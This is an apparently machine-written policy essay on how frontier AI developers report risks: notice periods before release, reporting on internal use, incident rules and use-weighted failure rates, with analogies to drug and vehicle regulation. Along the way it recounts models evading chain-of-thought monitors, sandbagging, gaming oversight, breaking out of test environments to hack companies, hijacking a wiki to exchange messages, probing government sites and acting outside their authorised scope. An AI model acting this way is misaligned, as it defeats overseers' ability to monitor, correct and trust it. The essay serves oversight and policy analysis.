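The House bill has a weakness similar to the 1938 drug law's. If the government doesn't finish the review on time, the developer may release the model. With the extension, the review could last 60 days, which Congress later decided was too short for drugs.

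Under Anthropic's draft, a court would decide whether the government could block a model. The only grounds would be a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The risk would also have to pass the damage and casualty thresholds that the state laws use to define "catastrophic" risk. A missing report alone would not be enough.

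### Counting the days for Astra

The state laws accept a report published at the moment of release, although the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's report as due "before" deployment. A developer can therefore meet the deadline by publishing on release day, which gives outsiders no time to respond beforehand.

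OpenAI published several documents about Astra, at different distances from the first rollout on 3 September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published | Distance from first rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A warning that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability | 27 days before |
| 1 September | Confirmation of the Critical level, selected test results, an outline of the safeguards | 2 days before |
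| 3 September | The system card | Same day |
| 9 September | A revised section on the model's alignment | 6 days after |
| 22 September | Corrected health scores; an appendix on the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models | 19 days after |
| 29 September | An appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra | 26 days after |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its own framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The state laws did not require OpenAI to warn anyone that early.

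But the early warning contained no test scores, and the fullest account came out on the day of release. On 1 September OpenAI described its monitoring of Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) as one of the safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Those findings would have given security researchers good reason to question the monitoring, but the first customers were already getting the model.

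The staged rollout reduced this problem a little. Only a limited set of organisations got Astra at first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The system card therefore came out before this larger group got access. A staged rollout can serve as a short notice period if the developer is willing to stop between stages.

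### Short testing periods

OpenAI released Astra at most four weeks after concluding that it might be Critical. In that time it had to measure the model's abilities, build stronger safeguards and test them. On 1 September it was still running a new round of red-teaming (staged attacks meant to find weaknesses). Two days later, the system card reported that new rounds were done.

The dates alone don't show whether four weeks was enough, but a later correction suggests that some of the work was hurried. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's health scores, which had been public for 19 days, because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. Health scores are less relevant to catastrophic risk than cyber results, but a similar mistake in a cyber test could have affected the decision to release.

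Outside testers usually depend on the developer for time and access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported having only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are also under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. One remedy proposed by the governor's experts is for state officials to assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies hire them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

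The federal framework doesn't guarantee testers a minimum amount of time. A draft of the June order allowed up to 90 days of government access, and the signed version cut this to 30. Both numbers are maximums, so a developer that offers five days is still within the terms. A reporting rule could set a minimum for outside testers. It could also require the report to give the start and end dates of each test, which would take the developer almost no effort and let readers judge whether the testing was rushed.

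### When the tested model is not the released one

Some of the Astra results OpenAI published on 1 September came from a version with special access for security work. OpenAI added a note that this was "not the default production configuration". Measuring the most a model can do is sensible, but a reader who missed the note would misjudge what ordinary customers were about to receive.

Models also change after release. OpenAI warns in the system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Two system cards could therefore list different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and both be correct, and Sol's launch report may no longer describe the version people use.

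Car regulators deal with this problem by testing vehicles from the production line. EU authorities must check samples after they approve a vehicle type. Japan added sampling tests in April 2026, after five manufacturers, including Toyota and Honda, acknowledged irregularities in their applications for approval.

For AI, part of this check could take much less work. A developer could file a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested checkpoint, a short code that would almost certainly change if a single weight changed. An inspector with access to the released model could then compute its fingerprint and compare the two. The filing would need to record filters, tools and instructions separately, because they can change while the weights stay the same.

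### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars had EPA certificates for years. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the company had installed software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The full pollution controls worked during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

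Volkswagen is one of 13 cases of false or faulty compliance documents that Deka and Sarkar collected from the car industry, all made public between 2012 and 2024. Routine verification exposed none of them. This is weaker evidence against routine verification than it looks, because the collection would miss any false document that was caught early and never made public. The cases still show that a determined company can get false evidence past an approval procedure for a long time.

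A language model could behave differently in tests even if nobody planned it. Its training includes many graded exercises, and it may learn to recognise when it is in one. OpenAI searches Astra's chain of thought for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. On 9 September the company revised this part of the system card to stress that the measurement covers only what the model writes down. It would not detect a model that recognises a test but writes nothing about it.

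Astra's ability to control its chain of thought makes the problem worse. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. This is not evidence that Astra does so without being asked.

The comparison with Volkswagen does not hold for responsibility, because Volkswagen installed the software, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test. Investigators could also look for Volkswagen's software, but an AI model has no separate piece of test-detecting code for an inspector to find. The good-faith exception in the state laws probably also protects a developer that reports such results honestly. Penalties alone will not solve this problem, so the tests have to improve.

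OpenAI used two methods that should help. One was to write some tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have learned them. In one of these tests, Astra worked around a warning or an access restriction in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could still have recognised that it was being tested.

The other method simulates how a model would behave in real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, then flagged the actions that looked misaligned. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model should find these simulations harder to tell apart from real use than an exam, though OpenAI cautions that its staff use the model differently from its customers. OpenAI can collect data on customers' use only after release.

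### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. No American law required a card at the time, so the public could rely only on the company's voluntary promises.

California's act would now treat the same release differently, because a public release counts as deployment whatever the developer calls it. A developer might invoke the exception for access given mainly for evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

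No court has clearly tested the deadline yet. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices. The complaint concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, so a ruling may not clarify when a transparency report is late or incomplete.

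A report can be on time and still need correcting. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the Astra system card. Lawmakers should probably require such a list and avoid penalising honest corrections, since a developer that expects a fine for correcting an error has a reason to leave it in place.

### What a notice period would cost

A fixed notice period is a lighter alternative to approval. The developer would publish or file its full report a set number of days before release. With a 30-day period, the developer in the earlier example could file on 1 April 2028 and keep its release date of 1 May. If its report was not ready until 1 May, it would have to delay release until 31 May.

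The main drawback is a month's wait for the model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, warns that even the voluntary 30-day window could delay customers' access to new capabilities. For a model like Astra, those customers include security teams that want to find flaws before attackers do. Another worry is foreign competition. President Trump postponed the May draft of his order after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, and said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

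These drawbacks are real, but a fixed delay does not accumulate from one model to the next. Under a 30-day rule, a company could still release a model every 90 days, each a month later than otherwise. Some of the wait would also overlap with work the developer has to do anyway. Early access for vetted security teams could reduce the harm to defenders, although that access could itself count as deployment under the current state laws, as with configuration D.

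If OpenAI had waited 30 days after publishing the Astra system card, the rollout would have begun on 3 October, after the company's corrections of 9 and 22 September. With a 14-day wait, only the first correction would have come before the rollout. One release is thin evidence for choosing a number, but two to four weeks looks reasonable for a closed model. A longer period is easier to justify for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it later.

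A developer should be able to tighten a safeguard during the notice period without restarting it, as long as the developer reports the change. If every change to the candidate restarted the notice period, a developer that found a weakness on day 25 would have a reason to leave it unfixed until after release. Further training should restart the period, because it produces a new checkpoint and can alter any of the test results.

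Requiring notice also depends less on the quality of one agency than requiring approval does. Under the June order, the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outside body can catch the agency's errors, and proposes independent assessors while accepting that they would add time. With public notice, anyone with the right expertise can object, but the developer can ignore them unless an agency or a court can stop the release. Notice would therefore work best alongside a narrow power to seek a court order, like the one in Anthropic's draft, so that a serious objection could lead to a decision before release.

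## Reporting on models used inside the company

Even a long notice period before release would miss the first part of a model's internal use. In the earlier example, the developer's staff use the model for 76 days before any public report is due. In that time, it could write code for its successor, generate training data or help test other models for dangerous behaviour.

Real developers have had similar periods of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, cites METR's estimate that the best internal models are on average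 about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### What a release trigger misses

Internal models often have access that no customer's model gets, including to training systems, model weights and security controls. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model with this access could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training data of later models, and that the damage could build up before anyone found it. Models already do some of the work of training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, has helped make their training more efficient.

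Some models are never released, so no public report on them comes due. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The test results were serious enough to stop the release, but the state laws did not require a transparency report about them because the model was not released.

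OpenAI might still have had to send California a confidential summary at the end of the quarter, but only if it had assessed the catastrophic risk from its own use of the model. When reporting depends on release, the agency therefore learns least about the models that developers consider too risky to release. One fix would be to require a short confidential notice to the agency whenever a developer postpones or abandons a release because of a safety result. The notice would need to give only the result and the developer's plans for the model, including whether staff will keep using it.

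### What developers could report

The state laws leave the content of the internal-use summaries almost entirely to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, offers 15 questions in four categories that the summaries could answer. For developers that won't answer all of them, it names one priority from each category. Charnock and colleagues expect these four to be informative with little burden or risk to the company.

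| Category | Examples of what the developer would report | Priority disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing spent on running these models | How the models' abilities differ from those of public models |
| Usage | The tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering | The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and the review method |
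| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards; scores on tests for misalignment | Which safety measures are in place |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access | Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and its planned response |

The share of changes that a human reviews is probably the most useful of the four priorities. An agency can track this number from one report to the next, and it bears directly on whether anyone would notice sabotage. Companies also need to report how the changes are reviewed, because an expert who approves 300 a day isn't checking them closely. Charnock and colleagues accept that the figure could expose gaps in a company's oversight and suggest that it may belong in a private filing.

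They gave lower priority to a few other items, such as the number of internal deployments running at once and how long each has lasted. An agency might still want the number of deployments, because without some kind of inventory it can't tell whether a report covers all of a company's internal models or just the ones the company chose to describe.

The two proposals also disagree about which models count. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the developer's research or core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. Delaney and colleagues include only systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards or come from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. In the earlier example, the ordinary model would stay in Charnock's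 scope but drop out of Delaney's on 1 May, when customers get it, even if it went on training its successor. The broader definition is better for a rule about internal use, since releasing a model to customers doesn't make its work inside the company safer.

### Fixed dates or changes in risk

A quarterly deadline is easy to enforce because the agency knows when a report is missing. But it is slow, since a developer can change an internal model's abilities, tools and permissions many times in three months. The reports are also not timed to the changes that matter.

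Delaney and colleagues propose tying reports to the developer's safety case, its structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument would cover means (whether the model is able to cause serious harm), motive (whether it is inclined to) and opportunity (whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it). The developer would then ask three questions:

1. Is the system in scope? If it isn't, nothing beyond the existing legal duties is due.
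2. Has something undermined the last safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, a new report is due within 14 days. It can be limited to the factors that changed if the rest of the argument still holds.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a routine report is due.

The routine report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Two dates from the earlier example show how much the 14-day trigger could speed up reporting. The permission granted on 10 April is a new detail added to that example.

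| Change | Quarterly reports alone | With the 14-day trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February: staff start using the model | 31 March, 45 days later | 29 February, 14 days later |
| 10 April: the model gets permission to change training code without human review | 30 June, 81 days later | 24 April, 14 days later |

The length of each report would depend on how much the risk had changed. After a large jump in capability, the developer would have to give a full account, with new red-teaming and tests of its controls. After a quarter with little change, it could mostly reaffirm the old safety case, refer to recent test results that remain valid, and update figures such as the number of people with access. This seems right, and it would save time for both the developer and the agency, which would have trouble finding two new pages in a 60-page quarterly report.

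Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days or at a significant change, whichever comes first, and they cite the safety-case trigger as one way to define "significant". They add that a developer should report a new use of a model on privileged work even if it thinks its old safety case covers the risk. They also caution that triggers rely on the developer to monitor itself, and that frequent triggers could encourage rushed reports.

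Relying on developers to monitor themselves is the more serious problem. A developer that decides a change is insignificant files nothing, and the agency has no way to know that the developer made that decision. Fixed reporting dates limit how long a change can go unreported, so a rule should require reports both on fixed dates and after significant changes. It could also name a few triggers that leave little room for judgement, such as the first internal use of a newly trained model or the removal of human review from a training pipeline.

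Neither proposal requires developers to report to the agency before internal use begins, but a rule could still require an assessment beforehand, like the 24-hour review Anthropic ran before putting Mythos Preview into wide internal use. The developer would have 14 days afterwards to write it up. Such a rule would also set an assessment date, which the state laws do not.

### METR's assessment of four companies

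Nobody outside a company can easily check what it reports about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. That is too optimistic, since the record is useful only if someone later finds out what was true.

METR tested one way of checking in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. The assessment covered each company's internal use as a whole from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not tied to any release. METR tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year.

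METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the internal agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it robust against serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. The developers had no deadline for covering such a finding in their transparency reports, because it came from how several companies used their models rather than from the launch of one.

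Participation in the pilot assessment was voluntary, and a company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could also redact non-public details, and METR flagged this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, partly to preserve its relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

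Outside readers can also find weaknesses in reports that companies publish voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An agency that only checked whether the report had arrived would have missed this weakness. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers include the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out, which would at least show a reviewer where to start.

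### Whether the EU Act covers unreleased models

In the EU, a developer's duties for an internal model depend on what counts as placing it on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, considers this exclusion alongside the Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". It argues that together they leave a structural gap, because the duties to test models and report incidents may not apply to a model still in internal testing.

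Pistillo sets out a way to close the gap without changing the Act. A model needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's computers before it can do much internal work, and together they make up an AI system. The Act applies to AI systems once a provider puts them into service, arguably even if only for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.

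If this is correct, the duties begin with internal use, and the developer in the earlier example would have to submit its Model Report by 15 February, not 1 May. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have an odd result, because the Act could then cover a company's internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on more capable general-purpose models.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo thinks these provisions support particular exemptions but hardly justify excluding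 all internal use. In EU law, a recital can guide how a rule is interpreted but cannot create one, so an argument that depends on Recital 97 is weaker than one based on an article.

The argument is strongest for a model that helps run a commercial product. It is weaker for one that only designs experiments or trains its successor, the use that most worries Delaney and colleagues, because the research exemption fits that work best. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an internal model is out of scope. That is sensible advice for a company, but a regulator shouldn't rely on such a contested reading. An amendment that named internal use as a trigger would be much safer.

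The Code of Practice fills only part of the gap. Its Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But unless Pistillo is right, the developer doesn't have to provide that description until the model goes on the market.

### Three incidents from 2026

Incident rules could catch some of what the scheduled reports miss, because an incident can happen at any stage. Three cases from 2026 give an idea of how well the legal definitions fit actual events. Only California's and the EU's rules were in force at the time.

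Hugging Face's systems were attacked on 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Without a death, an injury or a loss of around $1 billion, the breach could count as a critical safety incident in California only under the item on deception. Huxiu lists unauthorised communication among the behaviours OpenAI admitted to in its report. The state could argue that the agents were deceiving their developer to get around its controls, and that an unsupervised attack on a real company showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute both points, but the exception for tests would probably not protect it, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to provoke deception.

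If the July breach qualified, California's 15-day reporting period began by 20 July and ended by 4 August. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communication during tests in May and let the training continue. That communication might have been a separate reportable incident with an earlier deadline.

The case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be, and notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable and allows five days to report them, so a signatory in OpenAI's position had until 25 July. The Act's own definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, has no separate category for them. A company that hadn't signed the Code could therefore dispute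 whether the breach caused serious harm to property or infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

It could also dispute which model was responsible. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". This wording suggests that other models had smaller roles. If one of them was already on the EU market, the Act would apply to that model regardless of the research model's status. An attack by an unreleased model alone, during a test, might fall outside the Act.

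Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to deceive Anthropic to reach outside systems. The incident therefore probably fell outside California's definition. It better fits the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, if it was serious enough.

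OpenAI's Medicare portal case is one of the incidents from the summer in which its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed such incidents by 25 September, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Probing a website is unlikely to meet California's definition unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The probing probably isn't a serious breach under the Code either if the agents didn't get in.

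If an incident involving an internal model exposed personal data, other laws could apply. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out that all 50 US states require companies to notify people after certain data breaches. Whether those laws apply depends on what data was exposed. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach or other harm, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

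| Case | Developer knew by | Reportable in California? | California deadline if so | Reportable under the EU Code? | EU Code deadline if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 20 July | Arguable | 4 August | Probably | 25 July |
| Anthropic's evaluations | 30 July at the latest | Probably not | 14 August at the latest | Probably, if serious | 4 August at the latest |
| Medicare portal | 25 September at the latest | Probably not | 10 October at the latest | Only if a serious breach occurred | 30 September at the latest |

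The words "at the latest" matter because public disclosure proves only that the developer knew by that date. If Anthropic had worked out in May what happened in April, its deadlines would have expired long before 30 July. If it learned only in late July, it could have met every deadline even though about three months or more had passed since the first event. A deadline that starts at discovery does little to make a company search its logs.

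OpenAI filed an EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission confirmed the filing but wouldn't say when it had arrived, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

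Legislators could fix much of this by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by a frontier model to someone else's systems, even if no one is hurt and the developer has not released the model. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would suit such a rule better than California's 15 days. Each report should say when the event happened, when staff first noticed something wrong and when the developer filed the report. The agency could then see how long the developer took to notice, and ask why.

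## Reporting after release, from actual use

An incident report describes a single event. To tell whether such events are common, an agency also needs to know how much people used the model and in which configurations, and nobody has those figures on release day.

### What developers learn only after release

Four kinds of data start to arrive once customers have the model:

- how much use each configuration gets
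- how often the model fails on real requests, which include things no tester thought to ask
- the misuse that the developer finds, such as accounts it closes for fraud or hacking
- the safeguards that users defeat, and how long this goes on before the developer notices

A developer can test its safeguards before release, but it can't know which attacks people will choose. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that they worked for a security firm. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. A test that sends a model one openly harmful request at a time would probably have missed this method.

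The state acts require little of this information beyond reports on critical incidents, which is odd because they otherwise resemble the American self-certification rules for crash safety. Deka and Sarkar observe that self-certification moves much of the risk of bad evidence to the reports made after sale. Since the TREAD Act of 2000, car makers have had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about possible safety defects, including recalls abroad, which is a broader duty than any that frontier developers have.

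For AI systems in high-risk uses, the first draft of the EU's AI Act combined an assessment before sale with a plan for documenting performance over the system's lifetime, as Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) describe in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*.

### The use-weighted failure rate

The weighted average from the earlier example works for any number of configurations. Multiply each configuration's share of use by its failure rate and add up the results:

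use-weighted rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here s is a configuration's share of use, r is its failure rate, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the developer in the earlier example published a forecast of the shares on 1 May, and its customers then used the demanding configurations more than it expected.

| Configuration | Forecast share | Actual share | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to the actual rate |
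|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.120 points |
| B | 15% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.125 points |
| C | 4.9% | 14% | 1% | 0.140 points |
| D | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 0.080 points |
| Use-weighted rate | 0.292% | 0.465% | | |

The forecast rate was more than a third too low, although every test result was correct. C contributes the most, but it is neither the most popular configuration nor the most dangerous, so a report on those two alone would have left it out.

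Each configuration's share should be its share of the opportunities for the failure in question. For compliance with harmful requests, this is its share of harmful requests, which may be very different from its share of ordinary use. If people with bad intentions preferred the configurations with more tools, A, B, C and D might receive 30, 15, 50 and 5 per cent of the harmful requests. The weighted rate would then be 1.035 per cent, more than double the figure above. The developer can estimate this split only by looking for harmful requests in real traffic.

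A rule also has to specify whether "use" is measured in requests, users or something else. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages was lower, about 0.05 per cent, even though that count also included implicit signs. Both figures can be right, but a developer free to choose between them would probably prefer to report the smaller one.

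### Fuel economy, from projection to production

The closest model for this kind of reporting is the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme, which Congress created in 1975. It sets a standard for the average fuel economy of the cars or light trucks a company makes, so the company can sell inefficient vehicles if it sells enough efficient ones. The company's average depends on how many of each it builds, which it doesn't know until the model year is over.

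Car makers therefore report in stages. They send the first reports to NHTSA and the last one to the EPA, with a summary for NHTSA. CustomsMobile reproduces the rules for the first reports as they stood in February 2026.

| Report | Due for model year 2027 | Production figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-model year | December 2026 | Projected |
| Mid-model year | July 2027 | Projected, with updates |
| Supplementary | When a company that expected to meet the standard finds that it won't | Projected |
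| Model year | 1 May 2028 | Actual |

The first report doesn't always come before production. The statute called for one report in the 30 days before the model year and another about 180 days into it, according to a 1996 NHTSA notice, but the agency chose fixed months instead. According to NHTSA's *Automotive fuel economy reports*, the agency receives the December report early in the major domestic companies' production period and the July report near the end. AI rules that tied a forecast to a calendar date could have the same problem, because developers release models at different times of year. Making the forecast due at release would avoid this.

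In the December and July reports, the company lists each model type's fuel economy and projected sales, and calculates the average it expects. It must say whether it thinks the projections are representative. If they aren't, it has to explain why and describe the extra testing that would fix the problem. Each report must draw on all the information the company had 30 days before submitting it.

eCFR's *Procedures for Determining Manufacturer's Average Fuel Economy* requires the final report to give total production for the model year instead of the sales projections. A company officer, at least a vice-president, must sign to confirm that the production data are accurate, that the company has sensible procedures for collecting them, and that its staff followed those procedures. An AI developer could give the same assurance about its usage figures, since it already counts requests or tokens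 (the pieces of text that a model processes) to bill for them.

Reporting in stages lets an agency distinguish a poor forecast from a false statement. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the rules for heavy-duty pickup trucks and vans describe early reports as good-faith projections that may not match the final result. An AI rule should treat forecast shares the same way. Otherwise developers will hedge so much that their forecasts are useless and nobody learns from comparing them with what happened.

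For the invented model, the developer would include its forecast in the 1 May 2028 report, and a second report would give the actual shares for May through July. The developer would have a month to compile them, so the second report would be due on 31 August. The car makers' schedule would be too slow, because their final fuel-economy report arrives months after the model year ends, and by then an AI developer may have replaced its AI model.

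Congress cut the penalty for missing the programme's standards to zero in July 2025, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026). NHTSA then relaxed the standards to what it estimates is an average of 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, down from 49.3 mpg, according to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). Companies still had to file their production figures in 2026, so the government can see how far a company falls short but can no longer fine it. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) also amends the regulation on the December and July reports, so anyone who wants to copy that regulation should start from the version in force since 30 November 2026.

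### Averaging miles per gallon

CAFE uses a harmonic mean weighted by production. The company divides its total production by a sum in which each model type contributes its production divided by its miles per gallon:

average mpg = total cars ÷ (n₁/mpg₁ + n₂/mpg₂ + …)

Take one car that does 20 mpg and another that does 40. The ordinary average is 30. But if each drives 100 miles, the first uses 5 gallons and the second 2.5, which makes 200 miles on 7.5 gallons, or 26.7 mpg. With three 20 mpg cars for every 40 mpg car, the average is:

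4 ÷ (3/20 + 1/40) = 22.9 mpg

If a company projected equal numbers of two cars and then built three of the less efficient car for every one of the other, its average would fall from 26.7 to 22.9 mpg, even though neither car had changed.

The use-weighted failure rate needs no such correction because it already counts failures per request, like measuring fuel use in gallons per mile. The problem returns if a developer reports requests per failure, which sounds more flattering. Configurations A to D average 500, 200, 100 and 12.5 requests per failure. The use-weighted arithmetic mean of these figures is about 364, but the true figure for all use together is about 215 (1 divided by 0.00465). A rule can avoid this mistake by requiring developers to report failures per request.

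### Laboratory values and real driving

Even the final CAFE figure only partly measures actual use. It uses real production numbers, but the fuel economy of each model type comes from standard tests, with some credits added for features such as efficient air conditioning. The use-weighted rate of 0.465 per cent has the same limitation, because the shares of use come from customers but the failure rates come from tests.

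The EU has begun to measure how much fuel cars use on the road. New cars there carry a device that records how much fuel they burn and how far they travel. Manufacturers collect the readings over the air or during servicing and report them. Inspectors also collect readings at roadworthiness tests. Owners can refuse to share their data. The European Commission compares the results with the laboratory values from each car's approval.

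The Commission's first report on these data, in March 2024, covered cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 23.7 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and diesel cars 18.1 per cent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official values, which are calculated as if owners charged these cars often and drove many of their miles on electricity. Many owners didn't, so the gap could arise without anyone cheating as Volkswagen had. An AI test could easily have the same flaw if it used short conversations when customers hold long ones.

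Results in actual use can also be better than tests suggest. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a method for companies to account for the AI services they buy, cites a finding by Oviedo and colleagues that benchmarks run outside production overstate by 4 to 20 times the electricity that models use to answer requests. These benchmarks miss savings such as processing many requests together. The research covers open-weight models, so the range may differ for closed ones.

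An agency therefore can't safely guess whether tests overstate or understate failure rates. If it knew only that tests tend to be wrong, it might add a margin to every failure rate and penalise a developer whose model did better in use. It would do better to ask for both the test rate and the rate observed in use.

### Safety problems after drug approval

Medicines go through much more testing before sale than AI models do, and regulators still find new problems afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and public safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had at least one such event. The first event came a median of 4.2 years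 after approval.

Most of these events were not disasters. Only three of the 123 were withdrawals, and a new warning can mean that the system for monitoring drugs is working well. But the study shows that there is still a good deal to learn about a drug after it is approved.

One reason to require reporting after release is that tests before release can miss rare failures. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of producing no case. Similarly, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests will probably complete a safety test of 3,000 prompts without a failure, and then fail about 10,000 times in its first 100 million requests.

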